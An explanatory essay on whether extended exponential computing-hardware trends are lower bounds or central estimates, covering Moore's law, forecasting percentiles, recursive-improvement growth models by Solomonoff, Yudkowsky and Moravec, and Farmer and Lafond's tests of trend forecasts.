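# Whether past exponential hardware trends give lower bounds or central estimates for computing growth

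## What a computing trend measures, and what it means to call it a floor

Computing hardware has improved roughly exponentially since the first integrated circuits of around 1960. For long stretches, the number of transistors on a chip, its speed, and the work it does per dollar and per unit of electricity each doubled at fairly regular intervals. This interval is called the doubling time, and growth is exponential when it stays constant. To estimate how much computing power the world will have in ten or twenty years, forecasters usually start by extending such a trend, but they disagree about whether the result is a minimum, a best guess or an optimistic estimate.

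### Moore's line

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a complete electronic circuit whose transistors and other components are made together on one piece of silicon. In 1965 the trade magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next ten years of the components industry. His article, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), starts from the cost per component. For simple circuits, this cost is nearly inversely proportional to the number of components, because the same piece of silicon and the same package hold more of them. Past some point, the yield, which is the share of chips that work, drops so far that adding components raises the cost of each one. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some number in between. Moore estimated this number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach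 about 1,000 in 1970, when a component would cost a tenth as much to make.

The doubling refers to this cheapest size, which had grown by roughly a factor of two a year. Moore extended that rate to 1975, which gave 65,000 components. Six doublings in six years had led from one component to 64, and ten more would lead to 65,536. He had little evidence for the trend. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks counts four real data points on Moore's graph (8, 16, 32 and 64 components for the years 1962 to 1965), plus a single transistor standing in for 1959. Moore (1995) later wrote in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* that he "did not expect much precision" and mainly wanted to get across that the technology had a future.

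The line held up well over the next ten years. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, broke the 65,000-fold increase since 1959 into factors. The largest chips had grown about 20 times in area, and finer lines accounted for another factor of about 32. Together these make 640, leaving a factor of about 100, which Moore credited to "circuit and device cleverness" because designers had fitted components into space once used for insulation and wiring. Little of that space remained. In the most complex chip on his graph, a type of memory called a charge-coupled device, the working parts already lay side by side, and Moore thought that cleverness could add at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade, though the slower pace in fact began at once.

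Moore got the new rate by asking which causes of the past growth could continue, not by extending his graph, which still showed a doubling every year. Much of the later argument over hardware trends is also about which causes of growth can continue.

The 18-month doubling time often attributed to Moore appears in neither article. In *Keynote Transcript*, Moore (2003) told a conference of circuit engineers, "I never said 18 months." The figure came from an Intel colleague, David House, who had converted the growth in components into growth in processor performance, which he estimated would be slightly faster. By Moore's figures, the performance of Intel's processors had doubled about every 20 months since 1971.

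The industry also used the trend as a schedule. Brooks describes how every company making 16K memory chips knew from Moore's Law when customers would expect 64K chips, and so when to have samples ready. The Computer History Museum's *1965* calls the prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy. Some of the trend's regularity therefore comes from companies planning to meet it and, unlike a regularity of nature, could lapse if they stopped.

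### Six quantities under one name

Moore remarked in 1995 that "Moore's Law" had come to refer to almost anything in the semiconductor industry that makes a straight line on semi-log paper. At least six quantities go by the name, and they grow at different rates.

Transistor count is the number of transistors on one chip. Intel's *Press Kit* gives the usual modern wording of Moore's law, in which this count doubles every two years "with minimal rise in cost". In 1965, Moore also counted resistors, diodes and capacitors. Transistor density is the number of transistors per unit of chip area, so a manufacturer can raise the count without raising the density by making a bigger chip. Between 1959 and 1975, the number of components on the most complex chips doubled every 12 months. In 1975, Moore broke this growth into factors, one of which was the increase in chip area. The other factors account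 for a gain of about 3,200-fold, equivalent to a doubling every 16.5 months.

Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor completes per second. Smaller transistors switch faster, so clock speed rose with transistor density for a long time. But the two can diverge, because a processor can also do more work by carrying out more operations in each cycle.

Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar buys, and it is usually what a forecaster cares about. Measures of it differ in how they count operations. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts arithmetic operations on 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven decimal digits, and divides by the price in 2024 dollars. This misses the gain from newer chips that support faster arithmetic on shorter, less precise numbers, as many do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in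 AI, multiplies the operations by the length of the numbers in bits. It uses the maker's specified peak speed, which real workloads may not reach. On that measure, Nvidia's GB300, a recent AI chip, has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 of 2016 but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so its performance per dollar is about 37 times as high.

Operations per joule, or equivalently operations per second per watt, measure energy efficiency. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the doubling time for leading AI chips at about two years. Where electricity is scarcer than money, energy efficiency limits growth more than price-performance does.

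Installed capacity is the total computing power of all machines in use. Unlike the other five, it can grow without any improvement in chips if people buy more of them. According to Epoch AI's sales estimates, buyers spent about $3.8 billion on the AI chips in the dataset in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, both in 2025 dollars. Computing power sold per quarter rose about 40-fold, mostly because spending rose about 16-fold, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. The computing power that developers use to train notable AI models has likewise grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), primarily because they have used larger machines.

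The growth rate also depends on whether one measures total capacity or additions to it, which people easily confuse. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The rate varies with the kind of work, too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

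So calling "the trend" a floor is ambiguous unless it is clear which trend is meant. Price-performance could keep improving at its past rate for another decade while installed capacity fell well below its trend, because investors stopped increasing their spending.

### Why the line is straight

Suppose a quantity starts at N₀ and has a doubling time of T years. After t years it stands at

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

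Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the multiplication into addition:

log₂ N(t) = log₂ N₀ + t/T.

The right-hand side is a straight line in t with slope 1/T, the number of doublings per year. Moore drew his graph this way. Each notch up the vertical axis is one doubling, so 3 stands for 8 components and 13 for 8,192. On this scale, a shorter doubling time makes a steeper line. Super-exponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps getting shorter, curves upwards, and a slowdown bends the curve down.

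On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line, so extrapolating it only requires extending the line. The scale also makes large errors look small, since a forecast that misses by ten doublings is off by a factor of about a thousand. The table shows the consequences of four doubling times, all within the range that people have proposed for various computing trends.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Factor after 10 years | Factor after 20 years | Years to a 1,000-fold gain |
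|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | about 1,000 | about 1,000,000 | 10 |
| 18 months | 59% | about 100 | about 10,000 | 15 |
| 24 months | 41% | 32 | about 1,000 | 20 |
| 30 months | 32% | 16 | about 250 | 25 |

Each twenty-year figure is the square of the ten-year figure beside it, apart from rounding. Moore's two published doubling times, one year and two years, give growth figures that differ by a factor of 32 after ten years and about 1,000 after twenty. Even the difference between doubling every 24 months and every 30 months leads to a factor of four after twenty years.

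### Floor, middle and ceiling

A full forecast of an uncertain quantity is a probability distribution, which assigns a chance to every range of outcomes. The central estimate is the median, or 50th percentile, and the outcome is equally likely to land above or below it. A lower bound, or floor, is a level that the outcome is very likely to exceed. A convenient convention is to set the floor at the 10th percentile, which the forecaster gives the outcome a 90% chance of exceeding, and the upper bound, or ceiling, at the 90th. Neither bound is guaranteed to hold, and a forecaster who sets many floors and judges the odds well should expect outcomes to fall below about one in ten of them.

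Suppose three forecasters each extend a two-year doubling time for ten years and get a factor of 32. The first thinks growth will most likely be 100-fold and would be surprised by anything under 32. The second thinks 32 is the middle of the range. The third expects about 12 and would be surprised by anything over 32. All three have drawn the same line, so nobody could tell from the graph that they disagree.

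Statisticians know that the best single-number forecast depends on how it is scored. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated a volatile asset price and compared three people forecasting it a day ahead. A statistician knew the process that generated the prices and reported the true expected value. An optimist always answered 5 and a pessimist always answered 0.05. The statistician had the smallest average squared error, but the pessimist had a slightly smaller absolute error than the statistician (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist had the smallest relative error. Each scoring method favours a different summary of the distribution, such as the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error, and nobody had told the forecasters which summary to report. Gneiting recommends naming the summary or the scoring rule in advance.

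Percentiles also have a scoring rule. The rule for a 10th percentile penalises a forecast that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. A floor is therefore the right number for someone who will suffer badly if computing power falls short of the plan. Someone who mainly fears that cheap computing will arrive too early needs the ceiling.

The central estimate has to be the median here, because the mean can be badly misleading when growth is exponential. If each of the four doubling times in the table has a one-in-four chance, the mean growth factor after twenty years is about 265,000. Nearly all of that comes from the 12-month case, and there is a three-in-four chance that the factor is 10,000 or less. The median falls between 1,000 and 10,000. Percentiles also convert directly between scales, so the median number of doublings gives the median growth factor,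 which is not true of means.

The lower end of the statistical margin around a measured trend is not a floor for future growth. Epoch AI, for instance, estimates that the price-performance of AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 improved by 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. Compounded for ten years, the ends of that interval give factors of about 22 and 160. But the interval reflects only how precisely twelve quarters of sales data determine the rate in those quarters. It makes no allowance for the rate itself changing, which is the point in dispute.

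A floor on growth sets a latest expected date for any given gain. If doubling every two years is a floor, a 1,000-fold gain should take at most about twenty years, whereas twenty years would be about the minimum if that rate were a ceiling.

Moore did not say which percentile his trend line represented, and his wording supports more than one reading. In 1965 he expected the rate to continue in the short term, "if not to increase", which suggests a floor. He called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain" but saw no reason it would not stay nearly constant for at least ten years, which is closer to a central estimate. In 2003 he told engineers that "no physical quantity can continue to change exponentially forever".

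Later forecasters have turned each of these leanings into a position. Some treat the extended trend as a floor and expect growth to beat it, because better computers speed up the development of still better ones. Others treat it as a central estimate. They think the measured rate already includes the help that computers gave their designers in the past, and that growth is as likely to land above the line as below it. Still others treat it as a ceiling, or close to one, and expect growth to fall short because each further doubling takes more research than the last and physical and economic limits are getting closer.

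## The case for a floor: faster computers speed up their own development

Human brains have not become faster since 1960, so the people who kept the computing trends going thought at a constant speed. Forecasters who treat the extended trend as a floor expect computers to take over the research eventually. Each improvement in computers would then make the researchers faster or more numerous. If researchers of constant speed can double computing power every two years, these forecasters argue, researchers who keep speeding up should need less time.

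### Solomonoff's growing research community

Ray Solomonoff put this argument into equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, a slower rate than either of Moore's, and asked what would happen once a machine could do the work of a human computer scientist. Training such a machine would be expensive, but copying it would be cheap. Solomonoff thought it would take about ten years to make ten thousand copies, roughly matching the human computer science community. He reasoned that this would double the number of researchers, so the cost of computing would halve every two years instead of every four.

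In the model, c is the size of the research community, human and artificial together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, scaled so that R = 1 would buy, at the starting price, the equivalent of the whole human community in one year. Then

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c.

In the upper equation, the same budget adds more researchers as computing gets cheaper. The lower equation makes the percentage growth of price-performance, x, proportional to the number of researchers. A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that a community of size 1 doubles x every four years.

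To combine the two, note that x = (dc/dt)/R. Substituting this into dx/dt = A c x and integrating gives x = 1 + (A/2R)(c² − 1), and therefore

dc/dt = R + (A/2)(c² − 1).

Because c grows at a rate proportional to its own square, it reaches infinity at a finite time, whereas growth proportional to c itself would be exponential and stay finite at every date. Solomonoff calculated that time as 4.6 years for R = 1, 11.1 years for R = 0.1 and 21.5 years for R = 0.01, so cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long.

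Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost about ten million dollars in 1985. At that price, hardware equal to ten thousand brains would cost 100 billion dollars, falling to 100 million by 2025 if the trend held. Spending ten million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts the infinity point around 2036. He thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years, though he did not believe it would reach infinity, since infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped applying.

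He also acknowledged the weakest part of the model, the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. It had done so only because engineers kept introducing radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He saw enough candidate technologies to sustain progress for several more orders of magnitude. Beyond those, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". The feedback in his model speeds up a trend that he assumes would have continued anyway.

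### Four years to infinity

In November 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky summarized the argument in a few lines on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum about future technology. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Yudkowsky (1996) wrote that computer power doubles every two years, and therefore every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. A mind running at twice human speed does two subjective years of work in one calendar year.

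Suppose that artificial researchers begin at human speed. They take two years to double the speed of computers, and then move onto the faster machines. The next doubling again takes them two subjective years, but only one calendar year goes by. The one after that takes six months. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 / (1 − 1/2) = 4 years.

After n doublings, 4(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) years have passed. The gap to the plain trend is large even without the infinity. Ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000-fold, take just under four years instead of twenty.

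Solomonoff's and Yudkowsky's arguments rely on different hardware trends. In Solomonoff's argument, researchers become more numerous, so price-performance has to improve to make them affordable. Yudkowsky's researchers become faster, and cheaper chips can speed up a single mind only if it can spread its work over more of them.

Two days later, in a post headed *Sites* (1996), Yudkowsky told the list about his longer web essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. The economist Robin Hanson quoted its central passage in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (Hanson, 1998). The passage describes the historical doubling as the rate achieved by "constant, unenhanced minds". At that rate, computers would reach human equivalence around 2035, and within another ten years humans would account for a vanishing share of the world's computing power. Yudkowsky in effect treated this extended trend as a floor,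 calling it "a very pessimistic projection" because it leaves out what the new computers would do for research. He considered even the four-year sum fairly pessimistic, since it makes the researchers faster but not smarter.

### Hanson's objections and Yudkowsky's concession

Hanson had already raised the main difficulty in the message Yudkowsky was answering. Smarter beings might be better at improving themselves, but the task might also get harder so quickly that each step takes longer than the last. Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is also not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky still needed to justify the step from two years to two subjective years.

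Another subscriber, William Kitchen (1996), also writing under that heading, agreed that that step would follow if the technology played no part in its own development. But designers already relied on simulators, layout software and compilers that improved with every generation of machines, and there were many more designers than a few decades earlier, so the minds behind the trend had not really been constant. Kitchen expected machine designers to produce a curve much like the existing one, with a doubling time that was possibly shorter but still constant.

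The sum can account for Hanson's point about difficulty if each doubling takes k times as much subjective work as the one before. Each doubling also doubles the researchers' speed, so the next one takes k/2 times as much calendar time. With k = 1, this gives Yudkowsky's series. With k = 1.5, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, and the infinity point moves from four years away to eight. With k = 2, the extra work cancels the extra speed, and the doubling time stays at two years. If k is above 2, progress slows and computing falls below the old trend, even though the researchers keep getting faster. Yudkowsky's 1996 posts don't establish the value of k.

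Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question in September 1998. As Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he had invited 34 people to comment on the singularity, the writer Vernor Vinge's idea of runaway technological progress, and then opened the discussion to the mailing list for two weeks. On 18 September he posted the passage from Yudkowsky's essay and called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, but he could not find in it a clear rule for how fast hardware improves.

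Hanson considered two rules for what sets the rate of hardware improvement and saw problems with both. The first ties the rate to all the thinking done by humanity and its computers, but humanity grew for a very long time while computing hardware did not improve at all. The second ties the rate to the computation that goes into hardware research. Under that rule, the growth in the number of hardware researchers over the previous half century should have shortened the doubling time in proportion. Hanson believed that it had not, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He also did not expect hardware to improve twice as fast if the number of researchers doubled the following year, whereas Solomonoff's lower equation assumes that it would.

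Yudkowsky replied within three hours, in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), that he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback and not as a technical argument. He said that as an actual scenario it "does not describe a plausible situation", since nobody could justify an eighteen-month doubling time that continued forever, or the assumption that artificial researchers would have exactly the abilities of human ones. He defended it as a "least-case argument" because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought, each of which he expected to make progress faster still. Hanson replied the same afternoon that this had been by far the most technical argument about timing on Yudkowsky's web pages.

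The concession removes the four-year figure and the infinity, but leaves the claim that progress would speed up. Once technology can improve the minds that develop it, the speed of progress depends on how much progress has already been made, which is not true when researchers' abilities are fixed. It is therefore reasonable to expect artificial researchers to achieve more in a given period than human researchers would have without them.

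That is a weaker claim than saying that growth will at least match the extended trend. Human researchers working alone might have fallen short of the trend, as Yudkowsky allowed when he admitted that nothing guarantees the doubling time. Artificial researchers could then outperform humans and still fall short of it. A lower-bound argument also requires everything it omits to push the result upwards, but rising difficulty pushes it down. Yudkowsky considered the quality of thought the most important omission, yet fifteen years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he wrote that nobody had yet formally modelled smarter agents producing still smarter ones.

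### Moravec's equations

The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out how such a feedback would look on a graph. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used two quantities: W, the world's stock of relevant knowledge, and V, the speed and memory of computers. He assumed that every equal addition to knowledge multiplies computing power by the same factor:

V = exp(W).

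His reason was that independent inventions multiply one another's effects. If one invention halves the computation needed for a task, another doubles the computation done by the same number of logic gates, and a third fits twice as many gates into the same space, the three together make the machine eight times as effective.

Moravec then varied the source of new knowledge. He supposed that in the past, a constant number of humans added knowledge at a steady pace. In suitable units, dW/dt = 1, so W = t and V = exp(t), which is an ordinary Moore's law.

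If computers do all the work, knowledge W grows in proportion to their speed V, so dW/dt = V = exp(W). Rearranging gives exp(−W) dW = dt, which integrates to exp(−W) = −t if we choose t = 0 so that the constant of integration is zero. Speed is then V = −1/t, which rises very slowly while t is far below zero and becomes infinite at t = 0.

The case Moravec thought most realistic has both groups contributing, with dW/dt = 1 + V. The 1 is the steady human contribution and V is that of the computers. Because V = exp(W), the growth of computing power is

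dV/dt = V × dW/dt = V(1 + V).

Separating the variables and integrating gives ln[V/(1 + V)] = t, and solving for V gives

V = 1 / (exp(−t) − 1).

Far back in time, this curve is almost identical to the exponential exp(t). The ratio of the curve to the exponential is 1/(1 − exp(t)), which equals 1 + V. Computing power is 5% above the exponential when computers contribute 5% as much to research as humans do, and twice the exponential when the two contribute equally.

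If the plain exponential doubles every two years, one unit of t is about 2.9 years. The table shows both curves as t approaches the infinity point.

| t | Time before infinity | Plain exponential | With feedback | Excess over the exponential | Current doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 14.4 years | 0.00674 | 0.00678 | 0.7% | 23.8 months |
| −3 | 8.7 years | 0.050 | 0.052 | 5% | 22.8 months |
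| −2 | 5.8 years | 0.135 | 0.157 | 16% | 20.8 months |
| −1 | 2.9 years | 0.37 | 0.58 | 58% | 15.2 months |
| −0.1 | 3.5 months | 0.90 | 9.5 | about tenfold | 2.3 months |

The feedback becomes obvious on a graph only in the last few years before the end. Fourteen years before the end, it has shortened the doubling time by about five days, too small a change to detect in real data. Even at t = −2, less than six years before the end, computing power is growing by about 49% a year instead of 41%, and both rates fall within the interval of 36% to 66% that Epoch AI gives for recent AI chips.

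This defends the floor reading against the objection that decades of data show no sign of acceleration. But it isn't evidence for that reading, because the trend would be the same straight line if computers never contributed to research. The early data also do not constrain the date of t = 0. In Moravec's model, a forecaster would learn more by measuring how much of the research computers do than by looking at the trend.

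Moravec himself called V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching a larger stock of knowledge takes more computation. He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and computing power. Growth still became infinite in finite time with V = exp(√W), with a fourth root in place of the square root, and with V = W², where dW/dt = 1 + W² has the solution W = tan(t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2. Growth became exponential only when he weakened the link to V = W, which is also the starting assumption of Ray Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005).

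But the weaker links fit the past poorly. If humans add to knowledge (W) at a steady pace and computing power (V) follows V = W², computing power grows only as t², and its doubling time keeps getting longer. For that link to produce Moore's law, human research effort would have had to grow exponentially. Hanson's remark about the rising number of researchers matters here too, because a constant amount of human thinking did not produce a trend that needed an ever larger workforce.

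Moravec found a tidier version four years later. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let a quantity x grow in proportion to a power of itself slightly above 1:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), with the solution x = (n/(n − t))ⁿ.

This becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, and any exponent above 1 gives growth that becomes infinite at some finite date. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2010) likewise found that even small increasing returns tended to produce radical growth in the models he reviewed.

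For a forecaster, the size of the exponent matters much more than whether the equation reaches infinity. Suppose the doubling time starts at two years. With an exponent of 1.1, the equation reaches infinity in about 29 years, and computing grows about 135,000-fold in the first twenty, compared with about 1,000-fold for the plain exponential. With an exponent of 1.01, it reaches infinity in nearly 290 years, and computing grows about 1,300-fold in the first twenty, which is hardly distinguishable from the ordinary trend. Growth can also be explosive without reaching infinity. Moravec's equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x) leads to a double exponential, exp(exp(t) − 1), which is finite at every date but soon far exceeds any ordinary exponential.

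### Calendar time and subjective time

Yudkowsky restated the 1996 argument more carefully in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008). By then he considered Moore's law a red herring for predicting AI and used it only to illustrate what he meant by strong feedback.

Yudkowsky started with a man who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year. The bond raises the man's income once, so his total earnings still grow linearly. If he reinvests the payments, and the payments on those, his earnings grow exponentially. Similarly, a faster computer that gives its designers a one-time boost changes little in the long run. The growth curve changes lastingly only if each gain contributes to the next. Yudkowsky thought that chip engineers who merely use computers get only weak feedback of this kind, but a former Intel engineer disputed this in the comments.

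Yudkowsky imagined a strong feedback in which the engineers are uploads, software copies of human brains that run on the chips they design. Biological researchers experience one subjective year per calendar year, so the historical record can't show whether computing power grows exponentially in calendar time or in research time, the subjective time researchers have spent working. Yudkowsky preferred research time because chips improve through researchers' work rather than the passing of years.

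The hypotheses come apart when the researchers move onto the chips. Their subjective time then passes at a rate set by the speed of the computers:

dy/dt = R(y).

If R(y) = exp(y), then exp(−y) dy = dt, and the solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant. Computer speed is exp(y) = 1/(C − t), which becomes infinite at t = C. This is Moravec's case of computers working alone, except that y is subjective time rather than knowledge. If the first doubling takes 18 months, the next two take 9 and 4.5 months, and so on, for a total of three years.

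To show how strong this feedback is, Yudkowsky imagined giving the uploads chips from six doublings ahead without changing what they know. They would immediately make progress 64 times as fast in calendar time.

The derivation also partly answers Hanson. Doubling the number of researchers need not double the rate of progress, but here the researchers become faster rather than more numerous, and Yudkowsky pointed out that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. Rising difficulty no longer needs separate treatment, because R can be any curve, including one that flattens.

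This argument requires a very strong assumption. The historical curve came from a world in which the number of researchers, the market for chips and the investment in factories were all growing, and it carries over unchanged only if all of that growth speeds up together. Yudkowsky therefore imagined the whole population running on the chips, with robots that have equally fast hands and sensors, and said that this was not realistic. Hanson commented that the model was "extremely stark" and left out the usual elements of even the simplest growth models.

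The past trend can still be a lower bound even if some manufacturing steps never speed up. Suppose that a doubling initially takes two years, and that six months of it go into these steps while the other eighteen months shrink as researchers get faster. The doubling time then approaches six months but never falls below it, so growth never becomes infinite. This is consistent with Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which finds that growth cannot become infinite unless the time needed to complete the loop rapidly approaches zero. Ten doublings would still take only about eight years instead of twenty, so growth would remain faster than the past trend.

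An obstacle in the research itself is more dangerous to the floor. Yudkowsky supposed that human engineers would have run into trouble around 2020 and made no progress until a breakthrough in 2030. For the uploads, R is then flat over the same ten subjective years. Their computers stay at the same speed, so they have to work through the whole stall at a constant subjective rate. How long it lasts on the calendar depends on how fast they were already running. The stall would take about 57 days at 64 times human speed, but the full ten years at human speed, during which a line with an eighteen-month doubling time climbs about 100-fold.

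Faster researchers therefore reach each level of computing power sooner, but they do not raise the level at which progress stops. Suppose that uploads start at human speed, six doublings short of a permanent physical limit. They reach the limit in just under three years, whereas humans would have taken nine. The extended trend is a floor for those nine years, but after that it exceeds anything the uploads can build.

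## The case for a central estimate: what statistical tests of trend forecasts show

Solomonoff, Yudkowsky and Moravec reasoned from what computers might one day do for research. A forecaster can also check how past extrapolations of exponential trends turned out. If growth exceeded the extrapolated trend about as often as it fell short, the trend is a median estimate, and anyone who calls it a lower bound needs a specific reason to expect the future to differ.

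### The default expectation

Predictions that Moore's law would soon end were already an industry joke at the turn of the century. Transistor density then rose about another 300-fold in two decades, doubling roughly every two and a half years. The people predicting the end usually gave a reason, often a real engineering obstacle, but engineers kept overcoming the obstacles. A forecaster who lowered their estimate of the trend at every warning would have done worse than one who kept extrapolating it.

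This record is evidence against treating the trend line as an upper bound. It is much weaker evidence on whether the line is a lower bound or a central estimate, since a trend can also survive because growth regularly exceeds it.

In January 2018, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten argued against explosive growth in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He noted that a literal singularity requires the doubling time to shrink to zero. He knew of no theoretical basis for this, and thought that virtually nothing in nature or human society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano objected in the comments that human population had grown faster than exponentially for most of history, with its growth rate rising from about 0.001% a year to 1%. Moravec's equations also provide a theoretical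 basis of a sort, though it depends on their assumptions being right.

In his next post for Princeton CITP, Felten took ordinary exponential growth as the obvious alternative. A savings account paying 1% grows exponentially without making its owner suddenly rich, and a ten-billion-fold improvement in computing had not fundamentally changed human life. His main evidence came from chess, where skill is measured on the Elo scale and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of the time. The ratings of chess programs had risen in nearly a straight line for over thirty years, while hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, each doubling of a machine's intelligence adds only a fixed amount to its skill as a designer. Felten modeled this by making the growth rate of intelligence proportional to its logarithm, so that intelligence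 at time T grows like T log T, barely faster than a straight line.

That result depends on Felten's assumption that the designer's skill determines the absolute gain per year. In Solomonoff's and Moravec's models, research effort determines the percentage gain, and applying the logarithm to that gain instead produces an outcome close to Moravec's double exponential. The percentage version looks more plausible for hardware, because human designers produced exponential growth without becoming exponentially more skilled. The chess example gives good reason to doubt strong feedback, but it doesn't show whether the trend line is a lower bound or a central estimate. Felten's broader point, that those who predict an explosion carry the burden of proof, is easier to defend if extended trends have a good record.

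### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how large the errors in trend forecasts should be and then checked the result against history. They studied the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of a technology, such as one transistor. When the cost of a transistor halves, a dollar buys twice as many, so the results also apply to growth in transistors per dollar, with the sign reversed.

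Let y be the natural logarithm of the cost. The traditional way to fit Moore's law is to draw the straight line that passes closest to all the points:

yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ.

Here μ is the drift, the average change per year, and e is noise that affects one year only. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

In the random walk model, each year's cost starts from the previous year's actual cost, so the random shock n permanently affects later costs. Suppose a shortage leaves transistors 20% more expensive than the trend implied. A forecaster using the fitted line expects the price to return to that line, while one using the random walk expects it to fall at the trend rate from its current level. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

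To estimate the drift from the last m yearly changes, the forecaster averages them. All the intermediate costs cancel, which leaves

μ̂ = (yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ)/m.

The forecast for τ years ahead is the current value plus τ times this estimate. Its error is

τ(μ − μ̂) + (nₜ₊₁ + nₜ₊₂ + ... + nₜ₊τ).

The bracket on the right contains the shocks that have yet to happen. If each has standard deviation K and they are independent, their variances add up to K²τ. The term on the left comes from misjudging the drift. An average of m shocks has variance K²/m, and multiplying an error by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives K²τ²/m. The total variance is therefore

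K²(τ + τ²/m).

Forecast error comes mostly from new shocks at short horizons and mostly from error in the estimated drift at long ones. The two contribute equally when the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover.

Because the forecaster has to estimate K from the same short record, the errors divided by their estimated size follow Student's t distribution, which has somewhat fatter tails than the normal curve.

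### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. They dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall. The remaining 53 include transistors, memory chips and hard disks, but also beer, milk, solar panels and many industrial chemicals.

For each technology, the study started at a past date, estimated the drift from the five most recent yearly changes, and forecast every later year on record, up to twenty years ahead. It then moved the date forward a year and repeated the process, producing 6,391 forecasts in all. It divided each error by the estimated volatility of that technology so that it could pool errors from products as different as milk and transistors.

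The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula implies, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond put this down to shocks that come in runs, so that a better-than-average year tends to precede another one. They let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁.

Averaging costs over each year can produce such runs even when the underlying shocks are independent, which may explain part of the effect. With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well from three to twenty years ahead but were slightly too small at one and two years. The pooled errors also had roughly the distribution expected from 10,000 simulated copies of the dataset.

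The match is a little less impressive than it sounds, because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit the size of the errors. Estimating θ directly from each technology's history gives an average of about 0.25, which is inconsistent with the simulations. Most of the series are too short to settle the matter, and Farmer and Lafond say they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified. Still, a single value of θ fit all twenty horizons, which choosing it to fit the errors did not guarantee.

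In deciding whether past trends give lower bounds or central estimates, the direction of forecast errors matters more than their size. Farmer and Lafond found no statistically detectable bias in either direction for forecasts up to eleven years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than the extended trend, though few series are long enough to test such horizons. If past trends had been lower bounds on progress, actual costs would have come in below the forecasts about nine times in ten.

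Forecast errors also shrank as the record lengthened from four past changes to sixteen, by about as much as they would if the drift and volatility were constant. If the drift had kept changing, adding older data would eventually have made the forecasts worse.

Farmer and Lafond used the complete record to decide which technologies were improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. This excludes nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13% a year, and would exclude a technology that improved early and then lost most of its gains. The selection therefore makes the method look better. Many of the series also measure cost poorly, which probably makes the forecasts look worse. A television of 1970, for example, is a different product from one of 1950. The selection matters less for computing, which has clearly been improving for a long time. A larger worry is that only four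 of the 53 technologies are hardware, so the absence of bias was found mainly in chemicals and other technologies that improve slowly.

### Time or production?

A trend over time has no obvious cause, since time alone does not make chips cheaper. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. If Wright's law forecast much better than Moore's law, the extended time trend would be a poor central estimate.

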